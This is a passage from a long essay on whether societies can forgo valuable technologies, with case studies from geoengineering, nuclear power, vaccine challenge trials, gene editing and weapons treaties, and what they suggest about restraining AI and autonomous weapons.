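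Jedlička's best answer is that people may react early, while institutions still need them. The outcome then depends on how fast resistance grows and how fast that need falls. Suppose 10% of people are ready to strike or protest now, and the share grows by 10 percentage points a year. Institutions' need for people starts at 100% and falls by 10 points a year. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of pressure, and suppose institutions give way once it reaches 25%. The pressure is 28% after three years and peaks at just over 30%, so resistance can succeed. After nine years everyone is ready to protest, but the pressure has fallen to 10%. If the need falls by 20 points a year instead, the pressure never exceeds 18%, and institutions never have to give way.

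Slow organisational change would therefore help the protesters, and so would a continued need for people to control AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The school bans offer some further support for the institutional view, because the parents won by organising and pressuring public officials, and most of them weren't threatening to withhold their labour. But New York still depends on its residents as taxpayers and on its teachers as workers, and some of the teachers joined the campaign.

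One way to test the two views would be to see whether people still win concessions after AI has taken over most of their work. This would be more informative than further polls showing worry, which both views predict, or a few quiet years, since Jedlička allows for unrest that comes late and without warning. For example, truck drivers in several states might demand limits on driverless freight, some while shops still depended on them and others after most trucks had stopped needing drivers. If lawmakers agreed about as often in both situations, votes and public opinion would seem to influence policy even when drivers had little economic leverage. If drivers won only while they could still stop deliveries, Kulveit and colleagues would have the stronger case. Researchers would need to follow the same states before and after automation, because those that automated first might have been less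 sympathetic to drivers all along.

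## Have societies left valuable civilian technologies unbuilt?

The city's schools lost very little from the ban that parents won in New York. Giving up a technology is harder when somebody stands to gain a lot from it, and determinists doubt that people can do so for long. Restraint means declining to develop or deploy such a technology. A case counts only if the technology was feasible, some person, firm or state stood to gain from it, and concern about harm to others stopped them. Airships don't count, for example, because they mostly lost to faster aeroplanes. Nuclear power can count even where it became too expensive, if the expense came from rules that people adopted for safety.

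The research group AI Impacts looked for cases like these in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Its staff brainstormed, asked other people and read widely, then asked the same questions about each promising example. This method can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody counted the attempts that failed. Jeffrey Heninger completed three studies, on solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

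### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space, as large volcanic eruptions do. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, at least a hundred times the direct cost. Side effects, such as less solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

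Both sides of this comparison can be disputed. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) points out that climate models give different predictions of how rainfall would change in some regions. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies, which would make the benefit smaller.

Heninger considered the possible actors separately because each would receive only a small part of the gain. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies, which make $10–25 billion a year, might want to save their market but would risk a backlash from customers and governments. Large countries seemed the most likely to try. Heninger estimated their net gain at around $10 billion a year each, at most 1% of the global benefit.

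Opponents stopped geoengineering at an early stage. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments were still very hard to run. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so public funders rarely paid for research, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposed test. Researchers tried twice between 2010 and 2023 to test particles in the stratosphere, and failed both times. Nobody has measured the risks, partly because opponents blocked the experiments, and governments are unwilling to use a method with unmeasured risks.

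Campaigners have kept winning since then. Harvard researchers gave up their balloon experiment in 2024, after Indigenous and environmental groups prevented a test flight over Sweden, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. That year the city council of Alameda, California, halted a test of another method, spraying sea salt to brighten clouds. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025. The University of Houston Law Center (2026) counts 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification in 38 states since 2023.

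But restraint on research is weakening. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). ARIA, a British government research agency, has a £56.8 million programme that may include a few small outdoor experiments. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out 45 research activities, because after six decades nobody knows whether the world could ever use sunlight reflection responsibly.

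Private firms have also entered the field. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, but it had released only about a tenth of a ton of the gas by 2025. In December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*). Stardust Solutions has raised $75 million to develop silica particles that it hopes governments will pay it to spray (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). In a 2023 presentation to investors, Stardust proposed full deployment as early as 2035, though it says this no longer reflects its thinking. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* notes that the company reportedly has no current plans for outdoor tests.

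No treaty forbids any country from going ahead. Countries have proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, but neither passed. Researchers cited in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) interpret existing international law as weighing against use, but governments wrote those rules for other purposes. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. The players could not agree on how to govern the technology in any of the simulations, and strategic rivalry mattered more to them than the climate.

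Governments have nevertheless refrained from deploying geoengineering for about fifty years, probably because they have had little reason to go first. Unlike foragers who declined to farm, a country that declines geoengineering doesn't fall behind a rival that adopts it, because both countries get the cooling, along with any damage to their rainfall.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is more clearly feasible, since France gets most of its electricity from it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries have lost $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year by restricting it. Cheap power gave governments and electricity companies a reason to build it, but much of the benefit would have been cleaner air, which nobody can sell.

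Local protests against nuclear plants grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The United States didn't ban new reactors, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to safety oversight. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. In 1973 officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

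The fall in construction also gave engineers less chance to learn how to make plants cheaper, as they had been doing until about 1970. Rules that make a technology expensive can therefore keep it expensive long after the original protests.

The American case is ambiguous. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected in the 1970s, and high interest rates made large plants harder to finance, so many projects might have failed even under lighter rules. Germany is a better example of restraint, because it closed working reactors that it had already paid for.

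This restraint has weakened since Heninger's study. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 and Taiwan shut its last one in May 2025. But in 2025 Belgium repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power, and Italy's government approved a bill to allow it again, almost four decades after the referendum. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy twenty years of electricity for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed in 2019. People seem to have become less willing to forgo nuclear power as doing without it became more expensive. The war in Ukraine raised gas prices in Europe, and AI has increased demand for power in the United States.

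### Challenge trials for Covid vaccines

Researchers running an ordinary vaccine trial have to wait until enough participants catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need fewer people and less time. Scientists proposed such trials for Covid in March 2020. A British team didn't infect its first volunteers until about a year after the pandemic began, when regulators had already approved several vaccines.

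Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. These figures imply a constant 720,000 years of life for each month. The real gain depends on how much of the ordinary trials regulators would still have required. They would have wanted safety data from thousands of people, including older people whom nobody would have infected deliberately. Approval may therefore have come closer to one month sooner than eight, though even one month would have been very valuable.

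Medical ethics boards were the main obstacle. The United States made them a legal requirement in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts argues that the boards have a stronger incentive to reject trials than to approve them, because people blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anybody blames a board for the deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. The boards do allow some challenge trials, and scientists ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

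A company that ignored the boards would probably have lost its standing in medicine and any chance of approval. Companies may not have been strongly tempted to do so, however. AI Impacts points out that demand for vaccines was not changing fast, so Pfizer or Moderna might have sold about as many doses if they had started selling two months later. The public would have gained most. Restraint lasted only about a year, but that was nearly the whole period in which a trial could have sped up the first vaccines.

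### Reproductive cloning and heritable gene editing

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced in 2018 that it had cloned two monkeys. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Some people who can't otherwise have a genetically related child might want one, and clinics could charge them for it, but dozens of countries forbid it and the UN General Assembly called for a ban in 2005. Safety is another obstacle, since the Chinese team implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to obtain its two healthy monkeys. A similar success rate in humans would put many women and babies at risk, so it is hard to say whether ethical objections or the poor success rate did more to prevent human cloning.

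Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One researcher was enough to break the restraint on using this technology, but by late 2025 no other team had reported a birth from an edited embryo.

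Investors have since become interested. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive disclosed that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, and another firm, Manhattan Genomics, set out to correct disease genes in embryos. That same year, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease have an alternative to editing embryos, since a clinic can test their embryos and implant one without the disease. Editing would offer more if it could safely make children much healthier or more intelligent than testing can. Parents might then fear that their children would fall behind without it, and societies that have held back from editing would face competitive pressure that they have so far avoided.

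### CFCs and mirror life

The ozone treaty differs from these cases because countries gave up chemicals they already used on a large scale. Manufacturers and their customers stood to gain by continuing, and governments have restrained them for almost four decades. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join could not easily profit by supplying everyone else. Ozone loss also threatened the signatories' own citizens, so concern for others was only part of the motive. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case but has not studied them.

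Mirror life is a much newer concern. The proteins in living things consist of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Scientists may one day be able to build mirror bacteria, with both reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to control them. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

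Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away, so the case doesn't meet the feasibility test. Little money is at stake either. Drug developers are interested in mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make these without creating living cells. Critics worry that a broad ban would obstruct this useful chemistry. Two years of restraint is therefore weak evidence, though it shows that researchers will sometimes give up one of their own goals before a disaster happens.

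### A list of 160 candidates

Matthijs Maas, who collected the premodern examples of divergence, has also listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies get little attention, while failures of arms control are easy to remember. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. The true number of cases could therefore be higher than 160.

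However, many of the candidates would not pass the test used here. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network, and conflicts of interest within the state ended the development of French hovertrains. These projects might have turned out differently, but nobody gave them up to protect other people. They support the claim that technology depends on accident and politics better than the claim that societies can deliberately refuse it.

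Other technologies may have failed because they were worse. Electric cars were about as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the early 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, in a comment on the essay, finds this very implausible and thinks poor early batteries are a much likelier explanation. He points out that even in 1990, batteries stored only about a fifth as much energy for their weight or volume as in 2020. He is probably right about the main cause, since a car's range matters to almost every buyer.

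Many of the cases also involve only one or two countries. Italy's referendum kept reactors out of Italy, but Italy could still buy electricity from France, which had them. For a technology that can affect the whole world, a delay in one country may only change who builds it first.

### Who could have captured the gain

The main doubt about all this evidence, which AI Impacts shares, is whether anyone was strongly tempted. A technology may be worth a trillion dollars to the world and very little to whoever pays for it. Let *B* be the total benefit, *s* the share that the developer can keep, *C* the cost and *F* the expected penalty, including fines, lost customers and damage to reputation. A developer who cares only about its own gain will go ahead if

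*sB* > *C* + *F*

Suppose the total benefit is $1 trillion and the cost is $5 billion. A developer who can keep 1% of the benefit receives $10 billion, so an expected penalty of just over $5 billion would deter it. A developer who can keep 10% receives $100 billion, so the penalty would have to exceed $95 billion. The same public disapproval might therefore stop the first developer but have little effect on the second.

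Most of the cases resemble the first developer. Stardust's presentation to investors forecast revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, which is 0.15% of even the lowest estimate of the benefits of geoengineering. AI Impacts is unsure whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. But $10 billion is a large sum, and governments exist partly to pursue gains that no company can capture. They subsidised solar panels for that reason, so something else must explain their refusal to allow more nuclear power or faster vaccine trials, most likely concern about safety and fear of blame.

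### Substitutes and slow advantages

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can forgo a technology only if it has a good substitute or its advantage is slow to arrive. The civilian cases allow a rough test of this claim.

| Technology | Closest substitute | When the gain would come | What a refuser loses to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Cutting emissions, at much greater cost | Within months | Very little |
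| Nuclear power | Coal, gas and, later, renewables | Over decades | Some industry, if power is dearer |
| Covid challenge trials | Ordinary trials | Within months | Perhaps some vaccine sales |
| Reproductive cloning | Other fertility treatment | After a generation or more | Almost nothing |
| Heritable gene editing | Testing embryos | After a generation or more | Almost nothing so far |
| CFCs | Other refrigerants | At once | Some sales, unless rivals stop too |
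| Mirror life | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Unknown | Almost nothing so far |

Nuclear power, cloning, gene editing and CFCs all fit the claim, but challenge trials fit it badly. They were meant to save time, and the ordinary trials that could replace them took longer. The benefit would have come within months, and people can't recover it by shortening the pandemic now. Geoengineering is a weaker exception. Lazard notes that it could start to cool the planet within months, and the alternatives are much more expensive. But the worst damage from warming still lies ahead, and governments that have refrained so far may decide to use geoengineering when that damage arrives.

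So the claim is too strong, but a narrower one fits every row of the table. No state or firm in these cases would have suffered a severe loss to a rival by holding back. The drug companies could wait because ethics boards also restrained their competitors, and the treaty did the same for CFC makers. Civilian history therefore offers little evidence about restraint under heavy competitive pressure, and the history of weapons offers more.

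Restraint also lasted best where a few people could say no before the technology was established. Climate scientists influenced which experiments received funding, and ethics boards could stop a trial with a single decision. Both groups would have been blamed for an accident and gained little from success. Once an industry has customers and employees, many more people have a reason to fight a ban. CFCs are an exception. The industry was already large when they were banned, but its leading firms could sell the replacements.

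### How far these conditions hold for AI

AI developers can capture much more of the gain, because they charge for access to their systems or use them in their own products. In 2023, AI Impacts expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. A model also earns money soon after its release, whereas Stardust cannot earn anything from its particles until it persuades governments to become customers. Maas similarly argues in *Paths Untaken* that states and firms have found it easier to abandon projects that, unlike AI development, would take a long time, might fail and would produce nothing profitable along the way.

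It is also too late for a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering until 2006. Thousands of researchers have already built careers in AI, and companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash depend on it. Maas also listed public aversion among the factors that had helped restrain technologies in the past, but thought in 2022 that it was weaker or absent for AI. That has changed, at least in the United States, where most adults now think AI is developing too fast. But Germany's anti-nuclear movement took decades to close the country's reactors, and the public may not have that long to restrain AI.

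Some of the nuclear experience may apply to AI. Training a leading model requires large data centres and advanced chips that only a few companies can make, so a government would have relatively few sites and suppliers to watch. But inspectors could find it hard to tell a data centre training a powerful AI from one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power a developer needs.

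Partial success may also be worth less with AI than with nuclear power. Stopping nine out of ten planned reactors prevents roughly nine-tenths of the waste, but stopping nine out of ten AI systems might make little difference if a single one could endanger the whole world. Limits on deployment are also less certain to slow AI development. Nuclear engineers had to build plants to learn how to build cheaper ones, whereas an AI company could keep improving a dangerous system in its own laboratory as long as it had funding.

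Restraint is easier for particular uses of AI. A council that stops using software to assess benefit claims can go back to its own staff, and it doesn't lose residents to neighbouring councils by doing so. Public authorities in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States have cancelled or paused automated decision systems on at least 61 occasions, sometimes after lawsuits or public criticism, though some of these systems may have been dropped because they worked badly rather than out of restraint.

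## Can military rivals forgo a useful weapon?

Weapons are a harder test of restraint than drugs or power stations, because a state that goes without a useful weapon may lose a war, and its rival's advantage can come on the first day of fighting. Rivals also hide what they are building, and no court can hold them to their promises. Barnett and colleagues doubt that governments can forgo anything that brings a large, quick advantage, and they call nuclear weapons the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology.

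Governments have sometimes agreed on limits in peacetime and dropped them once they were at war. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites early rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine had to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to the paper, a ban is more likely to hold if it is clear which weapons it covers, people find the weapon more horrible than useful, states can check on one another, and few states have to agree.

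| Weapon | Military value | Could rivals check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Mostly, by tracking uranium and plutonium | Nine states have them, but most programmes ended without a lasting arsenal |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Hardly at all | The United States stopped, while the Soviet Union cheated on a treaty |
| Missile defence | Low in 1972, but possibly high later | Yes, by satellite | Two rivals held back for thirty years, then one withdrew |
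| Blinding lasers | Modest | Hardly at all | States banned them before any army had deployed them widely |

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They own about 12,187 warheads, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, compared with roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. States have started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

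Sweden was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had the engineers to build a nuclear bomb. Its supreme commander publicly called for one in 1954. But the governing party was divided, its women's organisation campaigned against building one, and some officers feared that a bomb would use up the money for aircraft. American officials discouraged the project too. Sweden gave it up and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

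South Africa went further and built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990. By then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the government had much less to fear from abroad. It was also preparing to give up white minority rule, and some historians think it didn't want its successors to inherit the bombs. International inspectors later compared the country's records with its stock of enriched uranium and found no sign that it had kept any weapons.

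South Korea stopped its secret nuclear weapons programme while it still had a dangerous enemy. It had begun the programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. American officials then threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for bombs.

Inspectors have an advantage with nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to make. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that at least two amateurs worked out plausible bomb designs in the 1970s, but says the nuclear powers still control the necessary uranium and plutonium fairly well. Inspectors can also measure these materials. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how neutron detectors distinguished the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty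 banned, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

Inspection took decades to become this good. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that, for each of three types of nuclear treaty, the strongest widely used inspection system has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had significant ones. That record would not include a perfectly hidden violation, but a state would find it hard to hide a whole arsenal for decades.

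Nuclear restraint is now weakening. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the number of warheads worldwide to start rising because states are dismantling old ones more slowly and deploying new ones faster, AFP reports. Ukraine's experience may also discourage others from disarming. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which Moscow still controlled, in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022.

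### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without asking any other country to do the same. Army tests had suggested that germs could infect people across very large areas. But germ weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that further American work would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

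The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. It did not provide for inspections, and these would have been difficult anyway because a factory can make vaccines and grow anthrax with much the same equipment.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

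Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had long believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too. They weren't, but the convention gave neither side a way to prove that it was complying. Diplomats spent much of the 1990s drafting rules for inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspectors would miss violations and might expose the secrets of legitimate laboratories.

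### Missile defence

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Such defences can weaken deterrence. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim could still fire back 100, which should be enough to deter the attack. If the attacker had interceptors that could stop 90 of them, only 10 would get through, and its leaders might be more tempted to strike first. To get 100 through again, the other side would need 1,900 warheads, assuming an attack still destroyed nine in ten. The side with interceptors would then want more missiles too.

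The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each, with no more than 100 interceptors. Each could check on the other by satellite, because missile defence needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow it. The Soviet government denied breaking the treaty until 1989, then admitted it and took the radar down.

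The United States announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and withdrew six months later, as the treaty allowed. It wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and it had much less reason to fear an arms race with a weakened Russia. The day after the withdrawal, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have cut long-range nuclear weapons but had never come into force. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

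### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. A Chinese company was offering one for sale by 1995, and the American army was close to producing another. The Red Cross campaigned against the weapons, partly by asking people to imagine thousands of young veterans coming home blind. The United States first opposed a ban but changed its position in September 1995. A month later, states agreed on a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the American army cancelled its laser.

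The ban on blinding lasers covers only those designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies can still use lasers to aim weapons, measure distances or dazzle people temporarily, so they gave up very little. Nobody inspects compliance, but no army is known to have deployed blinding lasers on a large scale since the ban.

### Did states give up only what they did not need?

Determinists can explain much of this record by saying that states give up only what they don't need. Blinding lasers added little to ordinary weapons, and the United States didn't need germ weapons when it had hydrogen bombs. South Africa disarmed as its enemies were leaving. Early missile defence worked so badly that the Americans shut their only permitted site within months of completing it. Nielsen mentions another weapon that apparently nobody has built, a hydrogen bomb containing cobalt. It has few military uses because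 it would also poison the country that used it, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared it could make the whole world uninhabitable.

Others argue that norms, alliances and inspections change what states think they need. Looking at what military planners wanted before the decision helps test the two explanations, because it stops determinists from claiming after every refusal that the weapon was never useful. Sweden's supreme commander and South Korea's president both wanted a nuclear bomb, so neither country gave up something its leaders had always thought useless.

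South Korea is the better evidence of the two. North Korea was as hostile after the decision as before, but South Korea now stood to lose its main ally if it went ahead. South Korea has still not built a bomb, although North Korea tested one in 2006. Determinists could correctly answer that American protection was a substitute for a South Korean bomb, but governments created this substitute and have to maintain it. The protection also depends on American nuclear weapons, so alliances of this kind can limit how many states have the bomb but can't eliminate it.

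The Soviet germ programme is evidence against both explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar nuclear arsenals, yet in the early 1970s the United States was destroying its biological weapons while the Soviet Union was building many more. So we can't work out what a state needs from its military position alone. The convention also made little difference to a government that wanted the weapons and expected to get away with it.

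Missile defence is somewhat better evidence that agreements matter. The technology was poor in 1972, so both sides gave up little at first. The treaty became more of a constraint in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan wanted a shield based partly in space. His officials proposed a looser interpretation that would have allowed more testing, but Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional one. Engineers were still far from a working shield, so nobody knows whether Congress would still have refused if the system had worked.

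Norms seem to have influenced the use of nuclear weapons more than their possession. As Nielsen notes, no country has used one in war for 81 years. Fear of retaliation explains why the superpowers didn't attack each other, but it explains less well why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none.

Governments at least partly chose how far nuclear weapons spread, and Kennedy's forecast suggests the weapons might otherwise have spread much further. Governments were much less successful at getting the strongest powers to give up the weapons they valued most. Barnett and colleagues are right about those powers, but their rule doesn't explain why so many other capable states stopped.

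### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. States therefore have to decide whether to delegate that approval to AI.

The military case for letting weapons choose targets without human approval is strong. Suppose 100 drones reach a base within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One operator can approve only 12 shots in that time, so the base would need nine operators working without a pause. An attacker can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that picks its own targets can keep operating without the link. Semi-autonomous weapons have already appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

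In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states had banned blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, as Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American government argued that the existing laws of war were enough and proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. The Red Cross replied that those laws don't adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. Britain, Germany and France suggested starting negotiations and leaving open whether the rules would be binding.

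*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Supporters first gave up the promise that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft called for states only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account of the result.

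Experts now have two years to draft rules whose legal status is still unsettled. The UN's disarmament chief called the decision a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Even if each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. But the same procedure produced the laser ban in 1995. The main difference seems to be that the leading military powers expect autonomous weapons to be far more useful than blinding lasers, which fits the determinists' explanation.

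The Pentagon's plans show how much it values these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more on each fight than the United States does. Congress must pass a law to create a full command, but if it doesn't, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has.

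The command will also handle drones that people control, so creating it isn't a decision to let machines kill without approval. But it could be operating before the experts in Geneva finish their draft. Its staff and suppliers would then have a reason to oppose strict limits.

Autonomous weapons also meet the other conditions for a successful ban poorly. The same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, and a software update could quickly remove the need for approval. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors have no AI equivalent of the neutron detector. Drones are also cheap, so a ban would have to bind many more states than the missile defence treaty did.

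Narrower limits may be easier to agree on. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other complies. But both have reason to fear an accidental nuclear war, and neither has much to gain from giving AI control of that decision.

Countries that want a full treaty could also negotiate it outside the convention, as Løvold suggests. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. That treaty held well until 2025, when Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay.

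Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on military AI, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They suggest rivals start with confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation rather than limits. For example, two armies might warn each other before testing drone swarms near a shared border. Neither would have to give up a weapon, but each would be less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

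## Could AI help rivals make agreements that hold?

An army that announces its drone tests in advance gains little if its rival thinks the announcement is a trick. Larger agreements need more trust, and AI could change how much rivals have to trust each other. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rivals fight when even the winner suffers losses.

### The deal that both sides should prefer

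Suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting does 10 worth of damage to each side. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both. This bargaining range is 20 wide, the sum of the damage to the two sides, so more destructive weapons make it wider.

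The calculation assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Two princes can't share a throne, but Fearon thinks states can usually solve this problem with payments or concessions on other issues. Mafia families have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

Private information can make the range disappear. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 50%, A won't accept less than 70 and B won't accept less than 40. With these costs, no deal is possible if the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

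Something like this happened in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But it had no easy way to convince Russia of its strength, because a weak Japan would also have claimed to be strong, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. Russia made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan went to war.

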